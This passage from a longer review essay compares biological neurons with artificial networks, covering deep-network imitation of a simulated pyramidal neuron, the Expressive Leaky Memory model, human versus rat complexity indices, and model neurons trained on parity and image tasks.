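McCulloch and Pitts had already shown that a network can compute functions that its individual units cannot. Cazé and Stimberg cite a 1989 theorem by Cybenko, one of several universal approximation theorems, for the principle that a large enough network of simple units can approximate any computation. For Boolean functions, the proof is short. The network has one hidden unit for each input pattern that should produce a "yes", with weights chosen so that the unit responds only to that pattern. An output unit fires if any hidden unit does.

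A single neuron with unlimited dendrites is also universal, since each branch can replace a hidden unit. The open question is therefore how many units, weights and operations the neuron and the network each need. The general construction does not help answer it, because it may require hundreds of thousands of hidden units for a function of only 20 inputs.

Three artificial units can replace the neuron that computed F, one for each of its two branches and one for the soma. In general, a neuron with K branches that each apply a simple threshold is equivalent to K + 1 units. A network can even need fewer units than a neuron needs branches. To determine whether an odd number of 10 inputs is active, a neuron whose branches each recognise one complete pattern needs 512 branches. A network in which every hidden unit receives every input needs only 10 hidden units and one output unit. Hidden unit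 k switches on if at least k inputs are active, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts the hidden units' outputs.

These counts apply only to inputs that are either on or off at a single moment. A real dendrite receives spikes spread over time, its NMDA spikes outlast the inputs that caused them by tens of milliseconds, and its branches influence one another through a continuously varying voltage. To reproduce this behavior, an artificial network needs a record of recent input as well as a unit for each branch, and its size depends on how closely it must match the cell.

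## How large an artificial network does it take to imitate one neuron?

The most direct way to find how large an artificial network must be to imitate a neuron is to train networks of different sizes to copy it and look for the smallest one that succeeds. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, did this for a simulated pyramidal neuron and needed a network with seven layers. The figure of about 1,000 artificial neurons comes from press coverage of their result. Three years later, another group copied the same simulation using a network with about one two-thousandth as many parameters.

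### How to copy a simulated neuron

Nobody can yet record every input and output of a living neuron, so Beniaguev and colleagues used a biophysical model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from a rat, which Hay and colleagues had built in 2011. Its dendrites contain 12 kinds of ion channel and can produce calcium spikes as well as NMDA spikes. Each of its 639 compartments has one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, so the model has 1,278 inputs. The experiment had four steps:

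1. They activated the synapses at random, at rates that rose and fell over periods of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. At its busiest, the input matched 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses firing four times a second. The cell itself fired about once a second on average.
2. They divided time into steps of 1 millisecond and recorded which synapses received a spike in each step, whether the cell fired, and the voltage at the soma.
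3. They trained artificial networks to predict the output spike and the voltage in each step from the recent input.
4. They tested the networks on simulations that had played no part in the training, and compared networks of different depths, widths and time windows.

Temporal convolutional networks worked best. Each unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every synapse at every millisecond of a short stretch of recent input. It computes its weighted sum, applies its function f, then moves forward one millisecond and repeats the calculation with the same weights. Units in later layers do the same with the recent outputs of the layer below. All are ordinary artificial units, except that their input is a record of the recent past.

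The main measure of success is the area under the curve, or AUC. For every millisecond, the network gives a probability that the cell fires. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Plain accuracy would be useless because the cell fires in only about one millisecond out of 1,000, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right about 99.9 percent of the time.

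Because silence is so common, even a model with a high AUC can make many errors. At an AUC of 0.991, the model assigns about nine of the 999 silent milliseconds in a second, on average, a higher spike probability than it assigns a randomly chosen spike. To turn probabilities into spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold that gave false alarms in 0.2 percent of silent milliseconds, or about two a second, which is twice the cell's firing rate. Many of these may be small timing errors, since a spike predicted one millisecond late counts as both a false alarm and a missed spike.

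The first test of the method used a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron whose voltage adds up its inputs, decays over about 20 milliseconds and resets after each spike. A network with a single hidden unit, given the last 80 milliseconds of input, reached an AUC of 0.9971. Spikes and millisecond timing therefore do not by themselves require a large network.

### Seven layers with NMDA receptors, one without

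The pyramidal neuron was much harder to copy. Networks without the convolutional structure failed to fit it, even when deep and wide. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9911 and explained 94.6 percent of the variance in the voltage at the soma. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021), the version published in the journal *Neuron*, reports that five to eight layers are needed and that the network still predicted well when the inputs were very different from those used in training.

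Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the model, leaving only AMPA receptors at the excitatory synapses. They raised the input rates so that the cell still fired about once a second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9913 on this modified model, compared with 0.9769 for a network of the same size on the original.

NMDA receptors make the neuron harder to imitate partly because their current takes about 70 milliseconds to decay in the simulation, so neighbouring synapses can interact even if their spikes arrive tens of milliseconds apart. The receptors also let inputs to more of the cell affect its output. When the simulated neuron lacked them, the artificial network's first-layer weights for the apical tuft were close to zero, indicating that inputs there had almost no influence on the output spikes. That network therefore had fewer relevant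 inputs and simpler interactions among them to reproduce.

Some of the difficulty of imitating a neuron arises within a single branch. Beniaguev and colleagues simulated nine excitatory synapses on a basal branch of a mouse neuron and found that a network with four hidden units could predict their effect on the soma. One unit responded mainly to recent input near the soma and another to recent input far from it. A third responded most strongly when synapses became active in sequence from the tip towards the soma. The fourth combined prolonged activity far from the soma with precisely timed input near it. When the synapses were activated in different orders, the network's predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the simulated values, compared with 0.86 for an earlier formula based on the direction of the sequence. The two-layer model gives each branch one unit, which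 can represent how many synapses are active, but representing the order and timing of their inputs took more units.

The network that failed to copy the full neuron and the one that succeeded differ much more in depth than in parameter count. The first had a single layer of 128 units, with 1,278 inputs and a time window of 43 milliseconds, which multiply to about 7 million weights. The second had seven layers and around 10 million parameters. Most of the parameters in both networks represent the input separately at every millisecond, and the extra layers that capture the effect of the NMDA receptors add comparatively few.

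### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* reported that most of the successful networks had about 1,000 artificial neurons. With 128 units per layer, five layers contain 640 units, seven contain 896 and eight contain 1,024. *A deep network worth of computations hiding inside a single neuron*, from the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, where the three researchers work, gives a range of 600 to 900. The difference between 600 and 1,000 matters little because all these numbers depend on the same choices of network type, layer width and required accuracy.

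Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound. A much smaller network might copy the neuron equally well, but their training procedure might not find it, and they searched only two families of networks. They published their simulated data so that others could look for smaller networks. London told Quanta Magazine that needing 1,000 artificial neurons does not make a biological neuron exactly 1,000 times as complex. He also said that a single layer might be enough if it were exponentially wider, though training it would probably take far more data and time.

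Counting layers has the same problem as counting units. Quanta Magazine suggests that if one neuron is like a five-layer network, a 50-layer network for classifying images might be equivalent to 10 neurons. This comparison ignores the width of the layers and treats layers trained to copy a neuron's electrical behaviour as interchangeable with layers trained to recognise objects.

### A much smaller network for the same neuron

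In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) suspected that the convolutional network was large because its structure was poorly suited to the problem. They designed a network that carries information forward in time, as a cell does, and trained it on the data that Beniaguev and colleagues had released.

The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron first smooths each input spike into a signal that fades over 5 milliseconds. A small network with one hidden layer combines these signals with the current contents of a few memory units, and calculates how each memory unit should change. Each memory value m then follows the rule

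m(t) = κ·m(t−1) + λ(1−κ)·Δm(t), with κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Δm is the change computed by the small network, λ scales that change, Δt is the time step and τ is the memory unit's time constant. A weighted sum of the memory values predicts the output. With a time constant of 25 milliseconds and steps of 1 millisecond, κ is 0.96, so a memory unit keeps 96 percent of its value from one step to the next and about 37 percent after 25 milliseconds. The single number τ describes a gradual decay that a convolutional network has to represent with separate weights for every millisecond.

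Spieler and colleagues also tested a version called Branch-ELM, which divides the synapses into branches. Each branch computes a weighted sum of neighbouring inputs, and only these sums enter the small network. The design is close to the two-layer model with memory added. The smallest Branch-ELM that reached the accuracy of the original study had 45 branches, 15 memory units and 5,329 parameters.

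The table compares these networks with the convolutional network and two simpler alternatives: a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron trained on the same data, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard artificial network with memory. The last column gives each parameter count divided by that of the integrate-and-fire neuron, which has roughly as many parameters as a single artificial unit with 1,278 inputs.

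| Model | Parameters | AUC | Multiple of a point neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.9117 | 1 |
| Branch-ELM, smallest | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 4 |
| Branch-ELM, 20 memory units | 8,104 | 0.9924 | 6 |
| ELM, 20 memory units | about 53,000 | 0.9918 | 41 |
| LSTM | about 266,000 | about 0.991 | 208 |
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.9911 | about 7,800 |

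The same simulated neuron is equivalent to about 4 or about 7,800 artificial units by parameter count, depending on the design of the network. Only the lower figure is informative about the neuron, because a large network's success does not rule out that a smaller one would also succeed. The smallest Branch-ELM has about 90 elements (15 memory units, 30 hidden units and 45 branch sums), roughly a tenth of the 896 units in the convolutional network, although a memory unit with its own time constant does slightly more than a standard artificial unit.

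Branch-ELM needs few parameters partly because its design uses the fact that neighbouring inputs in the data usually sit on the same dendrite. When Spieler and colleagues disrupted this order, its predictions became worse. The plain ELM neuron does not rely on the order of the inputs, and it needs about ten times as many parameters as the smallest Branch-ELM. The branch design reduces computation less than it reduces the parameter count. With 20 memory units, Branch-ELM has less than a sixth of the plain version's parameters but needs a third of the operations.

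Spieler and colleagues removed parts of the ELM neuron to find out what a good copy of a neuron requires. It needed between 10 and 20 memory units, far more than the one or two variables in most simple neuron models. Time constants of around 25 milliseconds were the most useful. Without the hidden layer, the predictions were much worse, so the inputs have to interact nonlinearly. But simple addition within each branch was enough, provided a nonlinear stage followed. This supports the two-layer model's account of what happens within a branch, although that model leaves out the many memory units the copy needed.

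Any estimate of the network size needed to imitate a neuron depends on the accuracy required. Spieler and colleagues set the threshold at 0.991 because Beniaguev and colleagues had treated that score as a good fit. A Branch-ELM with 10 memory units fell just short, at 0.989. Larger models did little better, and even an ELM neuron with nearly 300,000 parameters levelled off at about 0.9927. If 0.91 were enough, an ordinary point neuron would do. No experiment has established how accurate a neuron must be for a brain circuit to work.

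Spieler and colleagues also trained ELM neurons on standard machine learning problems, but those versions typically had 150 memory units and about 100,000 parameters, more than ten times as many as a good copy of the pyramidal neuron requires. They caution against drawing direct conclusions from these results about what a single cortical neuron can learn.

### Are human neurons harder to copy than rat neurons?

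Researchers can also keep the network fixed and measure how well it copies different neurons, instead of looking for the smallest network that copies one. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues applied this method to 12 human and 12 rat neurons in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, first posted as a preprint in January 2025. *PNAS* published the final version in July 2026 as *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*.

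For each neuron, they built a biophysical model and trained a temporal convolutional network with three layers of 128 units to imitate it. They adjusted the input rates so that every model fired about once a second. They then converted the network's AUC into a Functional Complexity Index (FCI):

FCI = log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000(1 − 0.9))

The denominator is log₁₀(100), which is 2. If the AUC is 0.9, the numerator is also log₁₀(100), so the index is 1. If the AUC is 0.99, the numerator is log₁₀(10), or 1, and the index is 0.5. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0. Each tenfold increase in ranking errors therefore adds 0.5 to the index.

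The human neurons had an average index of 0.380 and the rat neurons 0.224. There was no overlap: the lowest human value was 0.315 and the highest rat value was 0.251. The data page for the published paper, *FCI neuron TCNs* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, 2026), lists the values for all 24 neurons, which give the following averages for each layer of the cortex:

| Cortical layer | Human | Rat |
|---|---|---|
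| 2/3 | 0.422 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.378 | 0.228 |
| 5 | 0.374 | 0.245 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.214 |

The zero point of the index is arbitrary, so the averages of 0.380 for human neurons and 0.224 for rat neurons do not mean that human neurons are 70 percent more complex. Converting the averages back gives an AUC of about 0.994 for the human neurons and 0.997 for the rat neurons. The network therefore made about twice as many ranking errors on the human neurons, but it still predicted both very well.

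The index also varies with the random starting point used in training. The researchers trained three networks per neuron, each from a different starting point, and reported the lowest of the three values. For one rat neuron in layer 5, the values were 0.251, 0.270 and 0.315. This spread is larger than the difference of 0.036 between the averages for rat layers 5 and 2/3, which the preprint reports as statistically significant. The difference of 0.156 between the species is much more secure. The preprint also reports that the neurons' ranking was similar with two-layer and seven-layer networks.

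A network with only three layers, or 384 units, reached an AUC above 0.992 for all 24 neurons. It therefore met the 0.991 standard for every human neuron in the set, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues had needed seven layers for one rat neuron. Several differences between the models could explain this. Aizenbud and colleagues gave their neurons passive dendrites, with voltage-gated sodium and potassium channels only in the soma and axon, which left out dendritic calcium spikes. The rat neuron in the earlier study also had unusually strong NMDA effects, with a steepness factor γ of 0.08 per millivolt. For their human models, Aizenbud and colleagues used the slightly lower value of 0.077, which Eyal and colleagues had fitted to human synapses. An index value from one study therefore cannot be converted into a number of layers or units from the other.

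### What makes the human models harder to copy

Aizenbud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the synapses and in the shape of the dendrites, measuring 58 features of each cell's shape. The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index and accounted for 74 percent of its variance. The number of branches between two branching points accounted for only 29 percent. Total area and the length of the longest such branch together accounted for 81 percent, and four features together accounted for 88 percent.

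These percentages need some caution because the researchers picked the best combinations from many candidates and had only 24 neurons. The preprint also reports that 23 features explain the index completely, but a formula with 23 features and a constant has 24 adjustable numbers, so it can normally fit any 24 values exactly, even if the features are unrelated to them. The role of surface area is more convincing, but larger cells also had more inputs because the simulations placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite. Part of the added difficulty may therefore come from the number of inputs instead of what the dendrites do with them.

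To separate the effects of cell shape and synapses, the researchers gave all 24 cells the same rat synapses. The human cells still had a higher average index, but the difference was much smaller. Human synapses raised the index of both rat and human cells. They differ from rat synapses mainly in that they open larger conductances and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Changing only one of these properties raised the index slightly, while changing both raised it a lot. On one simulated human branch with both properties, the response rose suddenly once about 35 synapses were active together.

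The difference between the species therefore depends heavily on the synapse measurements. The human values came from Eyal and colleagues and the rat values from a separate modelling project, so differences in method may have contributed to it. The preprint cites a 2022 study by Testa-Silva and colleagues as evidence against stronger NMDA effects in human neurons.

### Does difficulty of imitation measure computing power?

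*The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), Hebrew University's press release on the *PNAS* paper, presents the index as a measure of computing power, on the grounds that a neuron that is harder to imitate must be more powerful. It also says that human neurons are more complex than those of "other mammals", though the study compared them only with rat neurons. It suggests that the sophistication of single neurons may help explain human intelligence.

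A cell can be hard to predict without computing anything. If a cell fired at random and ignored its inputs, no network could predict its spikes, so the AUC would be 0.5 and the index would be 1.35, far above that of any of the human neurons. The simulated neurons do respond to their inputs, so this example does not show that their scores are meaningless. But a high score shows only that a particular network predicted the cell poorly, and some of the behaviour that makes the cell hard to predict may be irrelevant to its function.

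All three studies also imitate a model of a neuron, not a real one. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine that real neurons might be even more complex, since the biophysical model probably leaves things out. The omissions plausibly include slow chemical changes and properties that modellers have not measured. Noise, however, could make a real neuron easier to imitate. If its response to the same input varies, the rest of the brain cannot depend on the exact millisecond of every spike, and a less precise copy might work equally well.

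In a 2021 discussion of a forum post, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* (St Jules, 2021), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving also objected that the original study had no reversed control, which would test how many model neurons it takes to imitate one artificial unit. It can take many of either kind of building block to imitate the other simply because the two are different. For example, it takes about 20 sine waves to account for 99 percent of the variance of a square wave, and about 18 flat steps to do the same for a sine wave, though neither is 20 times as powerful as the other. Irving guessed that accounting for this could easily reduce the figure of 1,000 by a factor of ten.

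Imitating one artificial unit would probably also take more than one neuron. Suppose a neuron fires at most 100 times a second and conveys a number by its spike count over a tenth of a second. It can then distinguish 11 values, from 0 to 10 spikes. An artificial unit with an 8-bit output can distinguish 256, so matching it would take about 26 such neurons with their spike counts added together. This estimate would change if the timing of spikes also carried information.

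The integrate-and-fire test of Beniaguev and colleagues answers part of this objection. A single artificial unit was enough to copy a point neuron, so converting between spikes and artificial units does not in itself multiply the number of units. But the unit had many more parameters than the neuron it copied. The point neuron had 100 synapses and a handful of constants, while the unit had 8,000 weights, 80 for each synapse, with one for every millisecond. It needed that many only because the network had no compact way to express a simple decay over time. The ELM neuron removes much of this overhead, which is strong evidence that the convolutional network's 10 million parameters were due more to the network's design than to the complexity of the pyramidal neuron.

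Irving's other objection is that a network may need fewer units per neuron when it imitates many neurons together, and he noted that one can construct cases in which the ratio shrinks to 1. For example, imagine 1,000 neurons that receive the same inputs, where copying any one of them takes 899 units to detect patterns in those inputs, plus one output unit. If all the neurons can use the same pattern detectors, the whole group needs 1,899 units, or about 1.9 per neuron. Neurons in the brain receive inputs that overlap only in part, so they could share much less. But the number of units needed to replace neurons one at a time is only an upper limit on the number needed to replace them all, and nobody has measured how many fewer a joint imitation could use.

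Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning in a cortical neuron changes only the first layer of the equivalent network, which represents the synapses, while the later layers describe fixed properties of the cell. If neurons of the same type had identical fixed properties, a large simulation could store those layers once for all of them. In the smallest Branch-ELM, 2,925 of the 5,329 parameters are synaptic weights. Sharing the rest would reduce storage to about 2,925 parameters per neuron, a little over twice the point neuron's 1,280. The number of operations would not fall, because the computer would still have to do the full calculation for each neuron.

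A neuron in which only the synapses can change can learn a much narrower range of functions than a seven-layer network in which every weight can change. Beniaguev and colleagues therefore suggested testing computing power more directly, by using the trained network to find synaptic settings that would make the neuron perform a useful task, such as classifying handwritten digits.

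## What tasks can a single model neuron be trained to solve?

Researchers can train a model neuron instead of imitating it. They choose a task, such as telling two kinds of image apart, and adjust the neuron's synapses until its spikes give the right answers.

An artificial network that successfully imitates a neuron has enough units to replace it, so the network's size is an upper limit on how many units the neuron is worth. Training a model neuron to solve a task gives a lower limit, which is the size of the smallest artificial network that does the task equally well. A neuron that outperforms one artificial unit is worth more than one on that task, but the comparison doesn't show how many more. To be worth 1,000, it would have to do something that no network of 999 units can do. Failures are harder to interpret, because a neuron may be capable of a task that the training method could not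 teach it.

### Training that ignores the dendrites

Rosenblatt's perceptron learns by strengthening its active inputs when it wrongly stays silent and weakening them when it wrongly fires. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) applied this rule to the same model of a rat layer 5 neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues used. They gave the model 1,000 excitatory synapses and random input patterns, each activating 200 of them. The model had to fire for half of the patterns and stay silent for the rest.

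When all the synapses were on the basal dendrites, the neuron learned 1,000 patterns perfectly and got 75 percent of 2,000 right. An artificial unit restricted to excitatory weights scored 100 and 77 percent on the same tasks. When the synapses were spread over the whole tree, the neuron's score on 2,000 patterns fell to 70.5 percent. When they were all on the apical tuft, it got 62 percent of 1,000 patterns right and 55.8 percent of 2,000, which is close to guessing.

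The tuft did badly because a synapse cannot raise the local voltage above 0 millivolts, however strong it becomes, and most of that voltage fades on the way to the soma. The learning rule strengthened the tuft synapses far beyond the plausible range of 0.2 to 1.3 nanosiemens, but the cell still failed. When Moldwin and Segev replaced these synapses with ones that inject current regardless of the local voltage, the score on 1,000 patterns rose to 98.5 percent.

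On this task, the neuron did no more than one artificial unit can do. But the perceptron rule treats the cell as if it only added up its inputs, so the experiment shows that dendrites need not prevent ordinary learning, without testing what computing power they could add.

### Training that uses the dendrites

To exploit its dendrites, a neuron has to change each synapse according to that synapse's effect on the soma, which depends on its position and on the activity of neighbouring synapses. Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, derived such a rule from cable theory. They extended the equations of a biophysical model to calculate how much the voltage at the soma would change if a given synapse were slightly stronger. This calculation is slow, and it uses information from all over the dendritic tree that would not be available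 at a real synapse.

Two quantities available at the synapse turned out to predict about 90 percent of the variance in these effects. One is how long before the output spike the synapse was active, and the other is the local dendritic voltage at the time of that spike. The rule changes the strength wᵢ of synapse i after each output spike by

Δwᵢ = −α · E · Σₖ K(Δtₖ, vᵢ)

K is the predicted effect, given the time Δtₖ since the synapse's kth input and the local voltage vᵢ. K is largest for excitatory synapses where the local voltage is between about −40 and −30 millivolts, the range in which NMDA receptors open most readily. E is a running average of the error on the current pattern, negative if the cell should fire and positive if it should not, and α sets the speed of learning.

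Bicknell and Häusser tested the learning rule on a model of a mouse neuron from layers 2 and 3, with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses scattered at random. In one version of the task, the cell had to fire for "green triangle" and "orange square" but not for "green square" or "orange triangle". It got 81 percent right on average. Without the voltage dependence of the NMDA receptors, it still got 78 percent. With every synapse moved to the soma, it got 53 percent, barely above chance. Omitting the local voltage from the rule reduced the neuron with NMDA receptors to 56 percent.

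The dendrites clearly helped, but 81 percent is a modest score. A single threshold unit with noise-free inputs can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, or 75 percent. A network with two hidden units, one for each rewarded combination, can get all four right. The small gap between 81 and 78 percent suggests that saturation in passive branches can provide most of the benefit that NMDA spikes provide here, although the neuron with NMDA receptors performed better with noisy input.

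Timing made a larger difference than either. Bicknell and Häusser enlarged the task to 49 combinations, seven features of one kind paired with seven of another, and compared three ways of delivering the same average number of spikes:

| Input | With NMDA spikes | Passive dendrites | All synapses at the soma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady firing in a few inputs | 73% | 72% | 62% |
| One burst per active input, lasting about 50 ms | 90% | 91% | 89% |
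| About one precisely timed spike per input | 70% | 71% | 72% |

With bursts, the point neuron was almost as good as the neurons with dendrites. A point neuron fires whenever its voltage reaches threshold, and training can arrange its synapses so that only the right pairs of features produce peaks at the same time. The cell can test a different weighted sum at each moment, much as a cell with dendrites can test a different one in each branch. A single artificial unit without memory has only one such sum, so part of a neuron's advantage over it comes from summing inputs at many moments rather than from dendrites.

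### Telling images apart

In *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, Jones and Kording (2020) modeled a neuron as a network shaped like a dendritic tree instead of simulating its biophysics. Each unit adds two inputs with adjustable weights, applies a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero, and passes the result to one unit in the next layer. The pixels of an image enter at the tips, and after about ten layers a single output remains at the soma. A second version repeats the whole tree up to 32 times, with every copy receiving the same image.

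They tested these trees on seven collections of small images. From each collection they chose the two categories that a linear classifier found hardest to tell apart, such as the handwritten digits 3 and 5. They compared the trees with that linear classifier and with ordinary fully connected networks, in which every hidden unit receives every pixel. One tree has about as many parameters as a network with two hidden units (2,047 against 2,050 for images of 1,024 pixels). Thirty-two trees have about as many as a network with 64 hidden units (65,504 against 65,600). The average accuracies were:

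| Images | Linear classifier | One tree | Two hidden units | 32 trees | 64 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 87.5% | 92.2% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 67.5% | 79.0% | 82.6% | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| EMNIST (letters) | 58.2% | 85.2% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 67.9% | 80.4% | 86.7% | 87.9% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 52.5% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 57.8% | 56.5% |
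| SVHN (house numbers) | 51.9% | 58.1% | 61.2% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
| USPS (postal digits) | 83.6% | 82.2% | 89.7% | 89.8% | 90.7% |

Jones and Kording emphasise that a tree beats the linear classifier and that 32 trees roughly match a fully connected network of the same size. But in their results, the network with two hidden units also comes within two percentage points of the 32 trees on every collection, with about one thirty-second of the parameters. On these tasks, a neuron with 32 repeated trees therefore performs about as well as three artificial units (two hidden and one output).

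The linear scores may also be too low. Jones and Kording divided the MNIST images into training and validation sets and then into ten separate batches, which left only about 1,000 training images of the two digits in each batch. Each image has 1,024 pixels, so the linear classifier had almost as many weights as training examples. Such a classifier tends to fit chance patterns in the training set unless its weights are constrained. This could explain why it scored only 58 percent on letters that a network with two hidden units could tell apart almost perfectly. If so, some of the trees' lead over the linear classifier comes from how the classifier was fitted.

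Repeating the inputs raised the average accuracy on all seven collections. Real neurons receive repeated inputs too, but Jones and Kording cite an average of about four synapses from one axon onto the same cell, so 32 copies is about eight times the usual number. A single photograph would need 3,072 inputs per tree, or 98,304 synapses for 32 trees, which is more than three times the 30,000 or so on a human pyramidal neuron. Realistic results for this kind of tree are therefore closer to the "one tree" column than the "32 trees" column.

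### Training through a digital twin

The most ambitious claims for a trained neuron come from the preprint *What can a neuron compute* (2026), in which Aizenbud and colleagues return to the rat layer 5 neuron. They introduce TwinProp, a method that trains a detailed biophysical model with the help of an artificial network that imitates it, called a digital twin. The method puts into practice the suggestion of Beniaguev and colleagues that a good copy of a neuron could be used to find synaptic settings for useful tasks:

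1. An artificial network learns to predict the biophysical model's response to the millisecond.
2. The network then takes the neuron's place. Task inputs reach it through synapses whose strengths and positions on the dendrites are adjustable.
3. Backpropagation, the standard training method for artificial networks, works backwards from an error in the output and calculates how each adjustable quantity contributed to it.
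4. The method changes the strengths and positions to reduce the error, and repeats the process until the neuron performs well.

The twin makes this practical because errors are easy to trace through the simple functions that make up an artificial network, and because such networks run quickly. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) reports that the earlier seven-layer copy of a layer 5 neuron ran several orders of magnitude faster than the full simulation. But training through a copy may settle on synaptic settings for which the copy is wrong, so a good score counts only if the biophysical model achieves it too.

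TwinProp adjusts the positions of synapses as well as their strengths, whereas Bicknell and Häusser's rule kept the positions fixed. TwinProp can therefore change which inputs share a branch. Poirazi and Mel estimated, using a counting argument, that this choice could increase a neuron's storage about tenfold.

According to *What can a neuron compute*, the trained neuron classified natural images and sounds with high accuracy, well above that of a perceptron or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved XOR, 10-bit parity (deciding whether an odd number of ten inputs is active) and randomly chosen Boolean functions. Harder tasks involved nonlinear events in more of the dendritic tree, including both NMDA spikes and voltage-gated channels. Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed these mechanisms or collapsed the dendritic structure. The preprint concludes that single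 pyramidal neurons are "powerful, noise-robust, general-purpose analog computational units".

The removal results fit the view that dendrites perform the computation, but how to interpret them depends on whether the neuron is retrained afterward. Training a cell with NMDA receptors adjusts its synapses to work with them, so removing the receptors would disrupt the cell even if another arrangement of synapses could solve the task without them. Bicknell and Häusser trained each version of the cell separately, and the version without voltage-dependent NMDA receptors lost only three percentage points on the task with four combinations. Parity is much harder, though, and passive saturation may not be enough to solve it.

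Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) developed *Jaxley*, software that trains a model neuron without the twin by tracing errors directly through the biophysical equations. This takes 3 to 20 times as much computation as running the simulation alone. They trained a neuron with a soma and two dendrites, divided into 12 compartments, to fire if either dendrite received strong input while the other received weak input, and to stay silent if both received intermediate input. A single threshold unit cannot do this if the intermediate pattern lies halfway between the other two, because its weighted sum is then the average of theirs and exceeds the threshold whenever both of theirs do. The neuron succeeded after training adjusted 72 properties of its channels and shape. Two hidden threshold units, each detecting strong input to a different dendrite, and an output unit that computes OR would solve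 the same problem with nine parameters.

### Parity and random functions in artificial units

Ten-bit parity seems the most impressive of the Boolean results because changing any one of the ten inputs always reverses the correct answer. The best possible perceptron, which fires when at least five inputs are active, gets only 638 of the 1,024 patterns right, or 62 percent. Beating a perceptron on this task therefore shows only that the neuron can compute more than a single artificial unit.

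A small network solves the problem completely. It has one hidden unit for each count of active inputs from 1 to 10, and its 121 weights and biases comprise 110 in the hidden layer and 11 in the output unit. The layer 5 model that Beniaguev and colleagues used has 1,278 synapses, more than ten times the number of weights and biases in the network.

A network with five hidden units can solve 10-bit parity if the inputs also connect directly to the output unit. The output unit counts the active inputs. The hidden units switch on when at least 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 inputs are active, and each subtracts 2 from the count. With seven active inputs, for example, three hidden units are on and the total is 7 − 6 = 1. The total is always 1 for an odd number of active inputs and 0 for an even number. This network has six units and 71 parameters, so solving 10-bit parity cannot show that a neuron is equivalent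 to more than six artificial units.

Single model neurons have solved parity before, but they needed more resources. The theoretical cell in *Neuron as a reward-modulated combinatorial switch and a model of learning behavior* (2011) has a separate cluster of synapses for every possible input pattern. For 10-bit parity, the paper lists the cell's size as 11,264, or 11 for each of the 1,024 patterns, compared with 121 for an artificial network. The cell learned the task in one pass by storing the whole table of answers, while the network took 9,896 passes.

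Parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of inputs are active, is hard mainly for units that add their inputs. If each active input counts as −1 and each silent one as +1, their product is −1 exactly when an odd number are active, so a single unit that multiplies its inputs needs no hidden layer. *Single Neuron for Solving XOR like Nonlinear Problems* tests single units of non-standard design on parity with 2 to 25 inputs. XOR, the two-input case, needs only a response that rises and then falls as input increases. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) reports such a response in simulated neurons. Moderate input makes the cell fire, while excessive input holds its dendrites at a plateau that suppresses firing. In the simulations, this response depended on when the inputs arrived rather than where on the cell they were.

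Random Boolean functions are a better test of general ability because they have no structure that a design can exploit. Four inputs have 16 possible patterns, so at most eight patterns can have the less common answer. A network can use one hidden unit to recognise each of those patterns. Its output unit then fires when any hidden unit fires if the less common answer is 1, or only when none fires if it is 0. Eight hidden units are therefore enough for any function of four inputs, and many functions need fewer.

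The required network grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, this construction may need 512 hidden units. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ threshold functions of ten inputs, which limits what each hidden unit can compute, and fewer than 2⁸¹ of nine inputs, which limits the output unit in a network with nine hidden units. Such networks can therefore compute fewer than 2⁹⁸¹ functions of ten inputs. Because there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, almost all of them need at least ten hidden units. A neuron that could learn most random functions of ten inputs would be worth at least 11 artificial units, including the output unit, and possibly many more. Random functions with more inputs could provide evidence that a neuron is worth a large number of artificial units, but the number of adjustable settings in the neuron limits how large that number can be.

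No such proof is available for images and sounds, so the only way to find the smallest adequate network is to train several. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. In Jones and Kording's results, the 32 trees beat the linear classifier on every collection but hardly beat a network with two hidden units on any. A perceptron and an integrate-and-fire neuron are reasonable baselines for testing whether dendrites help a cell. But to estimate how many artificial units match one neuron, researchers would need to compare the trained neuron with networks of 2, 5, 10 and 100 hidden units that receive the same inputs.

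### Could a real neuron learn these tasks?

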